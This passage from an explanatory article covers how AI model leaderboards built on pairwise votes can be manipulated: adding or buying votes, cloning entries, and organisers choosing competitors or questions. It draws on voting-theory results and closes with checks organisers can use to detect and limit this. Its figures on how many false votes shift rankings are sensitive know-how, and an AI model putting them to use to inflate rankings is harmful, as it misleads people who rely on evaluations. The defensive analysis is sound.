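As few as 500 extra votes moved some models in the ranking. Dividing the questions by type, such as mathematics or creativity, instead of by language raised models by up to 14 places, so watching for bursts of an unusual language would not be enough. Combining copies of other models with a favourable language raised one model 45 places.

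Luck probably accounts for part of these gains. The test included any language with at least 20 votes, and 20 votes are weak evidence of whether a model is good at Scots. Copying them thousands of times makes a lucky result look like certain evidence of skill. The gains were in fact larger for models whose best language had fewer votes. If someone asked new questions in Scots and collected new votes, the model might turn out to be ordinary.

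Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of extra votes needed to manipulate a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its total votes. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so a tenth would be more than 500,000. Its code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the test data, so they are more exposed.

### False and bought votes

The same study also measured how far false votes could raise a model if a manipulator knew which models each pair contained. Up to 10,000 false votes could raise 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places, and the largest gain was 20. Fewer than 2,000 could raise a model by two or three places. Votes on pairs that don't include the favoured model also help, because they lower its rivals' scores. Leaderboards can make this manipulation harder by requiring accounts, checking for voters whose choices nearly always benefit one model,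 and limiting how many pairs a user can skip without voting.

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) prove in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* that under Copeland, whatever a draw is worth, it is NP-hard to tell whether a briber who can change a given number of ballots can make a candidate win, or make one lose. If the briber can instead buy single comparisons, as on a leaderboard where people vote on pairs, a fast method finds the cheapest set that makes a candidate win, at least if a draw is worth nothing or a full point.

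### Organisers who change the field or the questions

An organiser can affect a result without changing any ballots, by choosing who competes and which questions count. Voting theorists call this *control*. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, studied an organiser who knows every ballot in advance and may add, remove or split up the candidates or the voters. For each type of move, they separated the rules under which it never works from those under which it sometimes does, and divided the second group by whether a computer can quickly find the right move.

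Adding candidates can never turn a loser into the Condorcet winner, because whoever beat it still does. Removing candidates can, and the organiser only has to remove every candidate that beats the one they favour. Adding or removing voters is much harder to plan, since one ballot affects many pairs. When candidates are ranked by first places instead, changes to the voters are easy to plan and changes to the candidates are hard. Two of the original proofs about Condorcet winners contained a mistake, which Faliszewski and colleagues corrected.

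They also answered the same questions for Copeland. For Borda, *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (Zhou, Wang and Guo, 2024) collects the known results and adds to them. The table shows how hard it is to find a successful plan when the organiser can make only a limited number of changes.

| Organiser's move | Make a competitor win, Borda | Make one lose, Borda | Make a competitor win, Copeland | Make one lose, Copeland |
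|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add competitors | hard | easy | hard | easy |
| Remove competitors | hard | easy | hard | easy |
| Add questions | hard | easy | hard | hard |
| Remove questions | hard | easy | hard | hard |

Making a Borda leader lose is easy to plan because only one rival has to overtake it. The effects of changes add up, so for each rival the organiser can work out how much each possible change would close the gap and pick the ones that close it most. Making a chosen competitor win is hard because the same changes must carry it past every rival, which is the problem C's developer faced with the training data. Under Copeland, changing the questions is hard to plan even to make someone lose, because a question can affect many pairs and matters only where it reverses a result.

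In the five-question example, removing any one of C, question 4 or question 5 moves B out of first place under Borda. Under Copeland, removing B or C leaves A first, but removing any one of the first three questions puts B first, because A then draws 2–2 with both B and C, while B beats C 4–0.

Computational hardness offers little protection in contests of normal size, as the last section showed for false ballots. An organiser willing to exclude up to three of 20 competitors has 1,350 options and can test them all in a spreadsheet.

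### Checks an organiser can run

An honest organiser can use the same small searches to find out how easily a result could be changed, and can remove some opportunities for manipulation before anyone competes.

The first step is to merge near-identical entries. Two entries that finish side by side on almost every question, or that come from the same owner and differ only in a setting, should count as one. Keeping the better of the two would reward the owner for entering twice and getting lucky, so the organiser can instead ask the owner to name one in advance, or pool the results of both. On a voting leaderboard, pooling keeps all the votes, which makes the merged entry's score more precise.

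The organiser should also fix the mix of questions before seeing any results, and publish the weight of each topic. On an open leaderboard, this means weighting groups of questions rather than individual votes. If Hungarian has a weight of 1%, then 10,000 extra Hungarian votes make the Hungarian results more precise but don't increase their weight. Results from small groups are noisy, so each group needs a minimum number of votes before it gets its own weight. Fleisig and colleagues also sketch a version of Bradley–Terry in which similar questions bring diminishing returns, but they have not tested it.

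An organiser can detect competitors who have prepared for the public questions by keeping other questions hidden. The hidden questions should come from the same source and have the same mix, so that a competitor who has seen neither set would do about equally well on both. A model that ranks 3rd on the public questions and 15th on the hidden ones has probably trained on the public ones, if the gap is larger than resampling the questions would produce. Each use exposes the hidden questions to the people who run the competitors, so the organiser has to replace them from time to time.

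Finally, the organiser can recompute the ranking without each competitor in turn. In the five-question example, only removing C changes the order of the other two, and only under Borda, so anyone who reports B as the winner should mention that B's place depends on C. If one owner has several entries, the organiser should remove them together, because removing one of five copies changes little. When there are few votes, it helps to compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random votes, as Fleisig and colleagues did, to separate a real dependence from noise.

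The organiser can do the same with questions by working out how many more the runner-up would have to come first on to take the lead. In the five-question example, it would need one more under either rule. A would lead the Borda count if it came first on question 4, and B would lead the Copeland ranking if it came first on question 1.
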